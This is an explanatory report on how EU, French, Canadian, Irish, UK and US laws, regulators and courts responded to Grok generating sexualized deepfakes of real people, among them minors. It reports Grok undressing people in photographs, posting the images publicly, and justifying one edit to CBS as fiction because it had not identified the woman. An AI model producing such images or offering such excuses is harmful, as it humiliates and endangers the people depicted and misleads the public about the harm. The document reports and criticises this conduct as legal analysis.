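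At that time the AI Act did little about sexualized images. It required labels on deepfakes, which Seck and Maier call ineffective because a label doesn't stop someone from making an image or compensate the person in it. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models also had to manage certain risks, but they could largely decide whether those risks included intimate images.

In March 2026 members of the European Parliament backed a ban on nudification systems. Two days later the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, added its own version, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. The two institutions reached an agreement on 7 May. It includes the ban and later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

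Parliament gave its final approval in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Members had to accept or reject the whole package, so the vote doesn't measure support for the ban itself. The law entered into force on 27 July, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), and companies had until 2 December to make their systems comply.

The EU's ban on nudification systems took effect about eleven months after the outcry over Grok. That is quick for EU legislation, largely because lawmakers were already discussing a suitable bill.

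### Whom the ban binds

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends Article 5 of the AI Act to add two prohibitions. One covers nonconsensual intimate images, videos and audio of an identifiable person. The other covers CSAM, regardless of consent. Both apply to "providers", who put an AI system on the EU market or into service, and to "deployers", who use one in their work.

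A provider breaks the law by supplying a system intended to make such material, such as a typical nudification app. A provider of a general-purpose tool breaks it only if the tool foreseeably produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. A wedding photographer who retouches pictures with an image editor with weak safeguards does not break it, nor does someone whose harmless request happens to produce a nude picture.

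The ban doesn't bind individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity, because Article 2(10) of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts them from deployers' obligations. A boy who uses a nudification system on a classmate's photograph is therefore not breaking the AI Act, although the Commission announced on 2 December that such systems can't be "used in the EU".

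Someone who makes a sexualized image of a real person may well be breaking criminal law. Many member states already prohibit such images, and from 2027 an EU directive on violence against women will require all of them to do so. But the directive, as Seck and Maier quote it, covers someone who makes an image and then makes it accessible to the public. If the maker keeps the image private, liability will depend on national law.

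This division of responsibility is the reverse of the one in most US state laws on intimate deepfakes.

### What counts as intimate and identifiable

Article 5 uses the term "intimate parts" but leaves the definition to recital 12, one of the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret an EU law. The recital lists the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. It excludes realistic pictures of partial nudity in which no intimate part is visible.

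The ban therefore probably doesn't cover an ordinary bikini picture. Seck and Maier predicted this in March and pointed out that many of Grok's pictures on X were of that kind. The ban probably does cover pictures of people in transparent bikinis, like the one Grok drew on a CBS reporter, and it might cover those of people in thongs. Minnesota's law counts even the inner thigh as an intimate part.

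The CSAM prohibition may leave a similar gap. It uses the definition in a 2011 EU directive, which covers sexually explicit conduct and depictions of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. Both prohibitions might fail to protect the schoolgirl whose selfie Grok altered to put her in a bikini.

Under the recital, a depiction is realistic if it presents the person's face, voice or body believably, even if the setting is absurd or the invented body looks nothing like the person's own. The ban does not cover cartoonish depictions or physically impossible bodies.

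Article 5 doesn't define "identifiable" either. The natural reading is that a person is identifiable if other people could recognise them, whether or not the software can name them. On that reading, a provider couldn't rely on the argument in Grok's reply to CBS that an edit counted as fiction because Grok had not identified the woman. The ban doesn't cover pictures of invented people.

The depicted person's consent must be explicit, informed and specific to the new image, so posting a swimwear photograph does not count as consent to a nude version. The law also allows harmless edits to existing nude pictures, such as changing the background, but not harmful ones, such as exposing more of the body. It would therefore still protect Mikomi, the costume performer who told Bloomberg that users treated her erotic photographs as permission, against versions that show more than she chose to.

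### When a general-purpose tool breaks the ban

Article 5 sets a two-stage test for tools with many uses. The first stage is whether the forbidden material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification. If it is, the system must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent the outcome and correct misuse that the provider observes or people report.

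Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The provider has to allow for foreseeable attempts to get around them.

Suppose a company sells a general photo editor built on its own model. It has never advertised the editor for undressing people, and it has a filter to block such requests. In a test, adults upload photographs of themselves and send 200 plain requests to undress the person shown. The filter stops 120. The other 80 requests each produce a picture, of which 50 show the person in ordinary swimwear or underwear and 30 show the person nude. The testers consented, but the system could not detect that, so the results show how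 it would handle photographs of people who hadn't.

1. **Purpose.** The company didn't intend the editor for this, so the rule against purpose-built systems doesn't apply.
2. **Foreseeability.** Only the 30 nude pictures count, because the other 50 show no intimate parts. But 15 per cent of plain requests succeeded, with no technical skill needed. The outcome is both foreseeable and reproducible.
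3. **Prevention.** The regulator would compare the filter with the state of the art. If similar tools let through two such requests in 200, the company would struggle to call its filter adequate. If they all failed about as often, it would have a better case.
4. **Correction.** If people had reported the failures for months and the company had done nothing, it would fail this part too. Acting quickly on each report would help, but would not make up for a filter that keeps failing.

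The company has probably broken the ban. If it improved the filter to block all 30 nude pictures but not the 50 others, it would comply, even though a quarter of the requests to undress somebody would still produce a picture that could humiliate her. The ban therefore gives companies a strong reason to prevent nudity but much less reason to prevent humiliating pictures that stop short of it.

The words "reliably" and "adequate" have no numerical threshold. In March, when the drafts called for "effective" safeguards, Seck and Maier had warned of the same problem, that each provider could interpret the word in its own way. Comparing a tool with the state of the art is an improvement, because a company can't choose its own standard and the standard rises as safeguards get better. But the available tests limit how accurate the comparison can be.

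Seck and Maier also wanted providers to explain their safeguards in enough detail for independent researchers to check them. Article 5 does not require this, so outsiders will still depend on small tests like those Reuters and CBS ran.

Providers could ask for proof of consent instead of refusing nude edits, but Seck and Maier worry that this would mean checking people's identities, which would put sex workers and others who need privacy at particular risk. Recital 12 reduces this problem because under it, only providers of systems built for intimate material are expected to collect and demonstrate consent. Makers of ordinary photo editors can refuse nude edits instead.

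A filter strict enough to stop nudification will also block some lawful uses, such as adults making artistic nude pictures of themselves. The lawmakers considered this interference with free expression justified because the ban covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people who haven't consented. That reasoning is sound for the legal definition, but filters are less precise than the definition, and a company facing a large fine will tend to block too much.

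### Who enforces the ban, and the first day

The Commission's AI Office has exclusive authority over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group makes both the model and the system, which probably covers standalone Grok. It also has authority over AI systems built into very large platforms, which covers Grok's account on X. The office can therefore examine both, whereas Ofcom had to leave image generation in standalone Grok out of its investigation.

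National authorities supervise the rest, probably including most nudification apps, since small operators tend to build on other people's models. TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* calls these authorities the primary enforcers.

Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. If the maker of the hypothetical photo editor had a turnover of €2 billion, its maximum fine would be €140 million. The AI Office can also order changes, make a company's promises binding, and impose daily penalties until the company complies. But the Office must first send the company preliminary findings and let it respond, so a contested case could easily take as long as one under the DSA.

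A person depicted in an image can complain without an account with the company. Individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. Ofcom, by comparison, has no duty to deal with individual complaints.

On 2 December, the day the ban took effect, the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether they had assessed the risk that nudification apps on their services could fuel gender-based violence, and what they were doing to stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps.

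The Commission made these requests under the DSA, not the new ban, and sent them to companies that help people find the apps rather than to the apps' makers. This is a sensible place to start because four recipients account for a large share of the ways people reach such apps, while the makers are numerous and often abroad. But a request for information only requires the companies to answer, and in its announcement the Commission mentioned no step against X, xAI or any particular nudification app.

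The Commission also published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore had to comply before they had final guidance on how reliable a safeguard must be. Makers of general image tools can reasonably complain about this, though it will matter little to nudification apps.

Small websites may be the hardest targets for regulators. Two months before the ban took effect, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in Parliament. But these counts include leftover search results and pages that may never have held an image. Manipulated pictures were still online for eight members, all women, or roughly 3 per cent of the women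 in Parliament.

Another 22 members appeared on what Shultz and colleagues call gateway sites, which place a link to a nudification app next to a politician's portrait or biography. Such a site may not supply an AI system, so it isn't clear that Article 5 covers it. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover these sites and the misuse of models that anyone can download. They also want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to be required to check whom they serve, since the sites are often offshore.

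### Enforcing the old law or banning the tool

Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are the best way forward when the Commission has yet to enforce the existing ones vigorously. A new ban can't help much if the authorities enforce it as slowly as the old rules. Existing rules already required X to assess Grok before deploying it. If X had done this properly, or if the Commission had insisted on it after its September 2025 request, X might have fixed the problem before December.

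Supporters of the ban reply that the DSA regulates platforms and mostly acts after the harm. Michael McNamara, the Irish member who helped lead the work in Parliament, said victims had previously been left to seek a remedy once they discovered an image. "Now we are stopping it at source," he said. Seck and Maier argue more precisely that the DSA works where a large platform has built in an AI tool, as X did, but doesn't cover a separate nudification app.

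| Situation | DSA duties on systemic risk | AI Act ban |
|---|---|---|
| Images Grok posted on X around the new year | Covered, and under investigation | Not covered, because the ban came later |
| A new bikini picture posted by Grok on X | Covered if it contributes to a systemic risk | Probably not covered |
| A nude picture made in standalone Grok | Doubtful unless it counts as a system related to X | Covered if safeguards are inadequate |
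| A small nudification website | Not covered | Covered |

Vergnolle has the better argument about the wave of images on X. The DSA already applied, it required X to act before launch, and it can take account of the bikini pictures that the new ban probably leaves out. Even if the ban had been in force in December 2025, it would have given the Commission a clear case only against the more explicit images.

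Her argument is weaker outside the large platforms. The DSA's risk duties would not have covered the app that pupils used in Almendralejo, however strictly they were enforced. The ban would have made it illegal to supply that app in the EU.

Neither law sets a fixed deadline for removing an image. Shultz and colleagues contrast this with new rules in the United States and Britain, which require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours. In the EU, a platform must act promptly once it knows about an illegal image, and the person depicted usually still has to find and report it.

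## Prosecutors and privacy regulators: France, Ireland, Canada and the UK Information Commissioner

The Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act regulate X because of what people can see there. Data protection law covers anyone whose personal information a company handles, so it protects a woman's photograph equally whether or not she has an X account. Regulators in Canada, Ireland and the UK have used such laws against X, and those in Canada and the UK have also opened investigations into xAI. French prosecutors are pursuing a criminal case that is only partly about personal data.

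Of the four authorities, only Canada's regulator is known to have reached a conclusion. In June 2026 it found that both companies had broken the law, but it had no power to fine them.

### How privacy law reaches people who are not users

Data protection law covers information about an identifiable person, including a recognisable photograph, no matter who took or posted it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart, almost anything a company does with such information counts as "processing", which requires a legal ground.

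Under the GDPR, a company can often rely on the contract its users accepted at sign-up as the legal basis for processing their personal data. That basis doesn't cover a stranger who never agreed to the contract. X would need another basis, such as the stranger's consent or a legitimate interest that the stranger's own interests do not override. It would struggle to show that a user's wish to see the stranger undressed is such an interest.

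The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that a deepfake is personal information because it appears to be about a particular person, even if what it shows is false. It rejected the view that a fake picture isn't information about that person because the body in it is invented. The Office's conclusion seems right, since people who see the picture will connect it with her.

Privacy law also has two practical advantages for the people depicted. First, it can protect them based on where they live, whereas X's geoblock depended on the user's location. The Canadian regulator claimed jurisdiction partly because X Corp. can handle the personal information of Canadians who use neither X nor Grok. Second, the law does not require a picture to show specific intimate body parts. A bikini picture of a real person is personal data, as a nude one is, although a regulator may judge it less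 sensitive.

### Canada: two breaches and no power to penalise

Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, opened his case against X Corp. and xAI on 15 January 2026 and published his findings on 11 June. He found that both companies had breached two duties under PIPEDA, the federal privacy law for businesses.

The first was the duty to obtain consent. PIPEDA generally requires express consent when information is sensitive, when its use goes beyond what the person would reasonably expect, or when it creates a meaningful risk of significant harm. Dufresne found that sexualized deepfakes met all three conditions.

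X Corp. and xAI agreed that they had no process for obtaining such consent, but denied that they needed one. They argued that the user who typed the request was the one collecting and using the photograph, and that PIPEDA's consent rules did not apply because users did so for "personal" and "artistic" purposes.

Dufresne answered that the companies' own privacy policies describe them as collecting what users submit or post. They had also built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business. A user's private motive doesn't make the company's activity private. European regulators will probably face the same defence, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activity by individuals. But under recital 18, the GDPR still covers companies that provide the means for such activity.

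The other breach was of PIPEDA's rule that a business may use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Dufresne weighed the sensitivity of the information, the business need, whether a less intrusive method was available at comparable cost, and whether the benefits justified the loss of privacy. He accepted that the companies had a genuine interest in offering an image tool, but not one that made sexualized deepfakes of people without their consent. He thought that safeguards installed before launch could probably have prevented the deepfakes.

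His report gives no figures for what those safeguards would have cost, so the claim of "comparable cost" is a judgement. The Reuters tests partly support it, since three competitors refused the requests that Grok usually granted.

In the strictest part of his reasoning, Dufresne conceded that checking consent might be impractical on a general social network or in a free chatbot, but held that this did not reduce the companies' obligations, particularly because they had created the difficulty themselves. He limited the finding to sexualized deepfakes and accepted effective blocking as an alternative. Applying the same rule to every edited photograph would make ordinary image editors nearly impossible to run. He described sexualized deepfakes as showing people in "sexually explicit situations", so it is somewhat unclear how he would treat a plain bikini picture.

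The companies disagreed with his conclusions and said they were taking all reasonable steps. In March, X Corp. told him that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. He objected that it was unclear what total had been halved. AI Forensics found a larger fall on the public account, but the two figures may measure different things, since X counted violations of its own rules. xAI supplied no measure of effectiveness for standalone Grok.

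In its updated privacy assessment, X Corp. described the December episode as evidence that its incident-handling procedure worked. Dufresne pointed out that the companies took more than ten days after starting that procedure to introduce technical blocks.

He made five recommendations:

| Recommendation | Companies' response |
|---|---|
| Suspend Grok Imagine on all products until the companies show that safeguards work | Refused as unwarranted |
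| Within six months, set up a formal process for anticipating privacy problems in image tools and other new products | Accepted, though the companies said they already had one and were refining it |
| Provide a yearly independent audit of the safeguards on the public account, the chat inside X and standalone Grok | Accepted |
| Within six months, show that they regularly look for sexualized deepfakes that get past the safeguards | Accepted |
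| Within three months, report progress on warnings to users and on assessments before release | Accepted |

The companies also promised quarterly reports with statistics. If they received the findings on the day of publication, the six-month deadlines fall around 11 December 2026.

Under current law, Dufresne cannot respond to the refusal by issuing orders or imposing fines, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) acknowledges. He can ask the Federal Court to order changes, but the release mentions no plan to do so. The Office uses the case to argue for new powers, and the government has promised to modernise the law.

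BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* slightly overstates the findings. Dufresne classed the complaint as "well-founded" and unresolved because the companies had not proved that their safeguards worked, but he did not find that the safeguards had failed.

Even without a penalty, the finding may influence how other companies design their products. Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reads it as a warning that developers may be accountable for foreseeable misuse of their systems, even if unintended. The two companies denied intending the deepfakes, but the finding still went against them.

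### Ireland's inquiry and the police cases

The Data Protection Commission (2026), Ireland's privacy regulator, announced its inquiry on 17 February. It is the lead authority for X across the EU and the European Economic Area because X's European company, X Internet Unlimited Company, is based in Ireland. Its decision can therefore cover people depicted in any of those countries.

The inquiry concerns the creation and publication of sexualized images of real people, including children, and names four articles of the GDPR:

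- **Article 5** sets out general principles, including that processing must be lawful, fair and transparent.
- **Article 6** requires a legal ground for the processing.
- **Article 25** requires companies to build data protection into a product's design and default settings.
- **Article 35** requires an assessment of the impact on people before a company starts high-risk processing.

Articles 25 and 35 could do the most to prevent a repeat, because a company must comply with them before anyone complains. X may also have the most trouble showing that it complied with them if its European assessment of Grok Imagine was as late as the one it gave the Canadian regulator.

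The inquiry is narrower than the Canadian one. It names X's Irish company but not xAI, and covers Grok's functions "within the X platform". A picture that someone makes in standalone Grok and never posts on X appears to fall outside it.

A breach could cost X up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes*. No decision is known. The Data Protection Commission has also been examining since April 2025 whether X could lawfully use Europeans' public posts to train Grok (Data Protection Commission, 2025). That earlier inquiry concerns training data, so a finding in it would not settle whether X should have let Grok undress people.

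Irish police are pursuing their own investigations, with 200 in January 2026 and 244 by March, about half of them related to CSAM. The regulator can order X to change its product but can't prosecute someone for making an image of a child, so neither kind of investigation can replace the other.

### The UK Information Commissioner: February, not October

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened formal privacy investigations into X and xAI on 3 February 2026, having asked both companies for urgent information by 7 January (ICO, 2026). Some reports from October 2026 make the investigations look new. Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, wrote on 9 October that the ICO had "confirmed" them, but did not say when they began.

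The confusion comes from an October release about a different project, in which the ICO spent two years checking how 11 developers of large AI models handled personal data. It paused that work with xAI when it opened the Grok investigation, which it described in October as "ongoing". The other ten developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made or promised changes. xAI left the project without doing so, though the formal investigation could eventually lead to stricter requirements.

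The ICO's investigation covers X's Irish company and xAI. It is examining whether they used people's data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built suitable safeguards into Grok's design. The ICO can therefore examine how standalone Grok makes pictures, which Ofcom said in January it could not investigate. The ICO can issue binding notices and fine companies up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It also accepts complaints from individuals.

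In *X marks the spot*, the law firm Macfarlanes calls the ICO's investigation "arguably the more straightforward" of the two in Britain. The legal question is simpler because the ICO doesn't need to decide whether each picture was a criminal intimate image. But the investigation has not been quicker so far. Eight months after opening it, the ICO had announced no finding, and it must consider the companies' arguments before making one.

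### France: from a referral to a judicial investigation

French prosecutors had been investigating X for a year before the wave of images. They started in January 2025 after two reports that X had manipulated its algorithm, one of them from Eric Bothorel, a member of parliament. They later expanded the investigation to include posts in which Grok denied the Holocaust, which is a crime in France.

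On 2 January 2026, three ministers reported "manifestly illegal" content made with Grok to the Paris prosecutor and demanded its immediate removal. Bothorel and another member, Arthur Delaporte, also complained. Prosecutors extended the investigation to sexual deepfakes the same day, according to Blick's *Grok, l'IA d'Elon Musk, accusée de diffuser des deepfakes*. The prosecutors noted that publishing a sexual montage of someone without their consent carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine. The ministers also alerted the French media regulator to possible breaches of the DSA.

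Investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February with Europol present. In a statement that day, the Paris prosecutor's office (Parquet de Paris, 2026) summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. It described its approach as "constructive" and said it aimed to make X comply with French law. X called the allegations "baseless" and the search "staged", and Musk called the search a "political attack", according to Hendrix (2026) in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*.

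Turki (2026) reported in *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X* that Musk did not attend. Prosecutors said his absence would not prevent them from continuing the investigation. Days earlier, the US Justice Department had refused to help them. In a letter obtained by The Wall Street Journal, the department accused France of "wrongfully regulating through prosecution" an American company's business, according to Petrequin (2026) in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"*.

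That criticism has some basis, because prosecutors who describe their goal as compliance do sound like regulators. The older allegations about X's algorithm are also more political than those about the images. But distributing CSAM or sexual deepfakes is a crime in France for anyone, and a prosecutor needs no political motive to investigate it. Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, also accused France of using criminal cases to suppress free expression, but he is not a neutral observer because the same prosecutor's office is pursuing a case against him.

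On 6 May, prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which puts independent investigating judges in charge. The Parquet de Paris listed nine groups of offences, including complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of minors, and distributing AI-generated sexual content that shows a person without their consent. The list also includes two personal data offences it had not listed in February, unlawful collection and inadequate security, though the statement does not connect them to the images.

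The prosecutors allege complicity for images of minors, but for sexual deepfakes they list distribution itself. This may be because Grok published its pictures on X through the company's own account. The distribution offence may not cover pictures that stay private in standalone Grok, since those have not been distributed to the public.

The French prosecutors' view that X could have prevented the images resembles the Canadian finding. According to Emirates 24/7's *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk’s X*, experts the prosecutors consulted believed safeguards could have stopped Grok from making sexualized images of minors and of victims of the fire in the Swiss resort Crans-Montana. No court has tested that opinion yet.

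Prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp., xAI and their holding company under formal investigation. This status makes someone an official suspect but is not a conviction or a decision to hold a trial. If the people summoned don't appear, the judges can issue a warrant that also places them under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Musk's absence can slow the case but not stop it, although questioning him would require him to come to France or another country to hand him over.

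The judges had apparently not taken that step by late August. *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026) reported then that Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, in a book due out on 2 September. No later step is known. Her book may help Musk's lawyers argue that the case is personal, since prosecutors rarely publish arguments against someone they are still pursuing.

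### The allegation that the scandal was meant to raise X's value

In March 2026, Le Monde reported that French prosecutors suspected a financial motive behind the scandal. The prosecutor's office confirmed that the controversy "may have been deliberately generated" to raise the value of X and xAI, according to eNCA's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value*. Prosecutors suspected the aim was to prepare for the planned June stock market listing of the company formed by merging SpaceX and xAI. They reported their suspicion to the Justice Department and the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

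X's French lawyer was not immediately available for comment. Musk criticised the French officials on X, according to The Connexion's *Elon Musk criticises French officials after they share information with US counterparts*. He later welcomed the Justice Department's refusal to help them, saying "This needs to stop".

This remains an allegation, and the prosecutors have not publicly cited any message or document showing a plan. Musk drew attention to Grok's bikini pictures, and X reported record engagement in early January. But he could have shared his picture as a joke, and the scandal also brought investigations and national blocks, which would probably deter investors. None of the nine groups of offences in the prosecutors' May announcement concerns market manipulation, so the French judges may never rule on the allegation.

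### Speed, powers and results

| Authority | First known step in 2026 | Targets | Possible sanctions | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris prosecutors | 2 January, extended investigation to sexual deepfakes | X Corp., xAI, their holding company, Musk and Yaccarino | Criminal penalties after a trial | Judicial investigation, no trial known |
| UK ICO | 7 January, confirmed contact with companies | X's Irish company and xAI | Binding notices, and fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover | Ongoing when last reported in October |
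| Canadian Privacy Commissioner | 15 January, opened case | X Corp. and xAI | None of his own | Two breaches found, four of five recommendations accepted |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | Contact with X in January, inquiry announced 17 February | X's Irish company | Orders, and fines of up to 4% of turnover | No decision known |

Dufresne, the regulator with the weakest powers, finished first, in just under five months. He kept the case narrow and covered both companies in one report to save time. His weak powers probably helped too, because a company has less reason to fight a finding that carries no penalty. They also let X and xAI refuse his recommendation to suspend Grok Imagine, the only one that would have taken the product away from users.

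None of the four authorities can claim credit for the January restrictions. The French referral and the ICO's first contact came before xAI's first block, but the companies say they were already working on the problem. The Canadian case and the search in Paris came after X had announced its main restrictions.

Later changes are nearly as hard to attribute. In response to Dufresne's preliminary findings, xAI also described better detection of images of minors and a new system it was developing that would consider a request's context, but by then it was also facing Ofcom, the European Commission and several lawsuits.

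The clearest result any of these authorities can claim is that the companies promised Canada independent audits. The audits are supposed to include statistics on how well the safeguards work on every version of Grok, including the standalone product that outsiders can't measure. The companies will send the audits to the regulator, but neither they nor Dufresne has promised to publish them.

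## Lawsuits by depicted people and action by US authorities

Canada's privacy commissioner could only recommend that xAI suspend Grok Imagine, but courts can order changes and award damages. In 2026, depicted people, an American city and a Dutch foundation sued xAI. One court, in Amsterdam, has ordered the company to stop Grok from undressing people in images. In the American suits brought by depicted people, the reported rulings concern whether women may stay anonymous and which court should hear their cases, not whether xAI is responsible for the images.

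### What a depicted person can claim against the toolmaker

A case against the user who typed the request is usually easier to prove than one against the toolmaker, because the user chose the target and generally knew that the person had not agreed. But the user may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. A successful claim against the toolmaker could also protect other people, though the plaintiff would have to show that the company itself did something wrong.

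One way is to treat the tool as a product with a defective design. The plaintiff argues that the maker could have reduced a foreseeable danger with a reasonable alternative design and chose not to. This suits depicted people because US product law also protects people who didn't buy the product, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes. The rival tools that refused the Reuters reporters' requests are some evidence that a safer design was available. xAI can reply that product law developed around physical objects and physical injuries, whereas Grok is a service and the harm is mostly distress and damage to reputation.

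Under privacy law, many US states let people sue a company that uses their likeness commercially without permission or presents them to the public in a false and offensive light. Defamation is harder to prove if viewers can tell the picture is fake, because they then don't believe anything untrue about the person.

Public nuisance means unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the right to clean water in a river. A nuisance claim lets a court consider the harm from all the images together. However, a private plaintiff normally has to show that she suffered a different kind of harm from everyone else, and courts disagree about applying nuisance law to products. Consumer protection law forbids unfair and deceptive business practices, but a depicted person may not count as a consumer of the tool, so a city or a state attorney general is often better placed to use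 it.

### Section 230 and images the company makes itself

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. A court may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user defames a woman on X, she can sue the user but generally not X, even if X ignored her complaint. Section 230 also overrides conflicting state laws, and X Corp. has relied on it against a different Minnesota law, on political deepfakes, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk's X sues to overturn Minnesota political deepfakes ban*. It does not protect services from federal criminal charges.

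The protection doesn't extend to content that the company helped create. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as a provider of it. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that a website loses protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful.

Section 230 probably doesn't protect xAI from claims about making the images, though there is little precedent for applying it to generated pictures. When a user asks Grok to undress a woman, he supplies a photograph of her clothed and a line of text, and Grok generates the exposed body that harms her. xAI could argue that Grok is a neutral tool, like a word processor, and that the user decides what it produces. That argument has some force where a user worked hard to get past a filter, but it is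 much weaker where a plain request succeeded. Grok also differs from a word processor because it creates the content itself and publishes it from an account xAI runs.

X Corp. has a better defence when a user makes a picture in standalone Grok and then posts it on X. A plaintiff can try to avoid this defence by suing over the product's design instead of the publication. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the same appeals court let parents sue the maker of Snapchat over a filter that displayed users' speed, after their sons died in a high-speed crash. It held that Section 230 did not bar a claim about the company's own design. This helps explain why lawyers describe Grok as a defective product.

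### Ashley St. Clair's case and the dispute over where to sue

St. Clair sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January, and the case moved to federal court almost immediately, according to her lawyers in C.A. Goldberg's *Filed* (2026). She alleges that Grok altered real photographs of her to show her naked and in other sexual contexts, and that xAI left the images up despite her public and private requests to remove them (Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026)). Newsday reports that one original showed her fully dressed at 14 and that the altered version put her in a bikini. She is seeking compensation and punitive damages.

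*Mother of Elon Musk’s son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images* (Delouya and Gold) notes that X had announced its main restrictions before she sued, so her lawsuit can't have prompted them.

xAI responded with a lawsuit of its own in Texas, accusing St. Clair of breaking its terms of service by suing in New York. On 20 October a federal judge in Texas refused to dismiss that case, as Clough (2026), in *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*, reports. The judge's refusal doesn't settle whether she broke the terms, and it has no bearing on whether xAI is responsible for the images. But it leaves her fighting the company in two states, which adds to the cost of complaining.

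xAI can use this tactic because St. Clair was herself a user. A woman who never accepted the terms of service hasn't agreed to sue in a court of the company's choosing. For once, a depicted person may be better off for not having been a customer.

### The proposed class action

On 23 January, a South Carolina woman using the name Jane Doe sued xAI in the federal court for the Northern District of California. She had posted a clothed photograph of herself on X on 2 January, and the next day found that Grok had publicly posted an altered version showing her in a revealing bikini. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) lists eleven claims in the suit, including product liability, negligence, public nuisance, defamation and invasion of privacy.

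More than a hundred people saw the picture in the three days it was online, and according to the complaint, X refused to remove it. The picture was not labeled as AI-generated, and Doe feared that her employer or colleagues would think she had taken it herself. The missing label matters for the defamation claim, which depends on viewers believing the picture was real.

The complaint argues that xAI abandoned standard safeguards and didn't properly test whether Grok could be made to misbehave. It also cites Grok's published standing instructions, under which the chatbot had no restrictions on adult sexual content unless a policy section said otherwise. The complaint concludes that xAI "expressly programmed" Grok to make any adult sexual content a user requested. That goes further than the quoted instruction, which doesn't mention pictures of real people. But the instruction does support the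 narrower claim that xAI relaxed a general limit without adding a specific one to protect real people.

Doe wants to represent other depicted people in a class action. If a judge approves the class, a single case could decide the claims of people who cannot afford a lawyer or would recover too little to justify suing. xAI can object that the pictures and the harm differed too much from person to person for the claims to be decided together.

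Two later rulings probably come from this case, though the available reports don't name it. On 30 July, a federal judge in California let a group of women suing xAI keep their names secret, finding their fear of harm and retaliation reasonable (Kim (2026), *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). On 28 September, a California judge refused to pause a proposed class action over Grok's deepfakes or move it to Texas (Konnath (2026), *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

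The ruling on names removes one of the main deterrents to suing, because a woman who wants strangers to stop looking at sexualized pictures of her has good reason to keep her name out of a widely reported lawsuit about them.

### Teenagers, a city, an abuse survivor and an MP

On 16 March, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in California, alleging that a Grok user had turned images of them into child sexual abuse images without their knowledge. They want damages and an immediate order banning Grok from producing such images. Because consent is irrelevant for minors, the case does not raise the question of how a filter could check for consent.

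The City of Baltimore sued xAI on 25 March under consumer protection law. A city can bring such a case without asking any depicted person to testify about the images of her, but it must connect the harm to a business practice, for example by showing that the company misled the public about its safeguards.

In September, Robins-Early reported in the Guardian on an abuse survivor who alleges that xAI's chatbot used photographs of her. If a plaintiff can show that a company trained its model on abuse images, the company can't blame a user, because it chose the training data before anyone typed a request. This is hard to prove because outsiders rarely know what the training data contained.

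In the UK, the MP Jess Asato sued xAI on 3 June for misuse of private information, alleging that people had used Grok to make fake sexualized images of her. She must first show that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy, which the court then weighs against freedom of expression. xAI may argue that an invented body reveals nothing private about her. But English courts have previously protected false information about private matters, and the Canadian commissioner rejected a similar argument about personal data. No ruling in her case has become public.

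### What US law requires of toolmakers and platforms

| Measure | Who is liable | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, criminal offences | People who knowingly publish intimate images without consent, or threaten to | In force since May 2025 |
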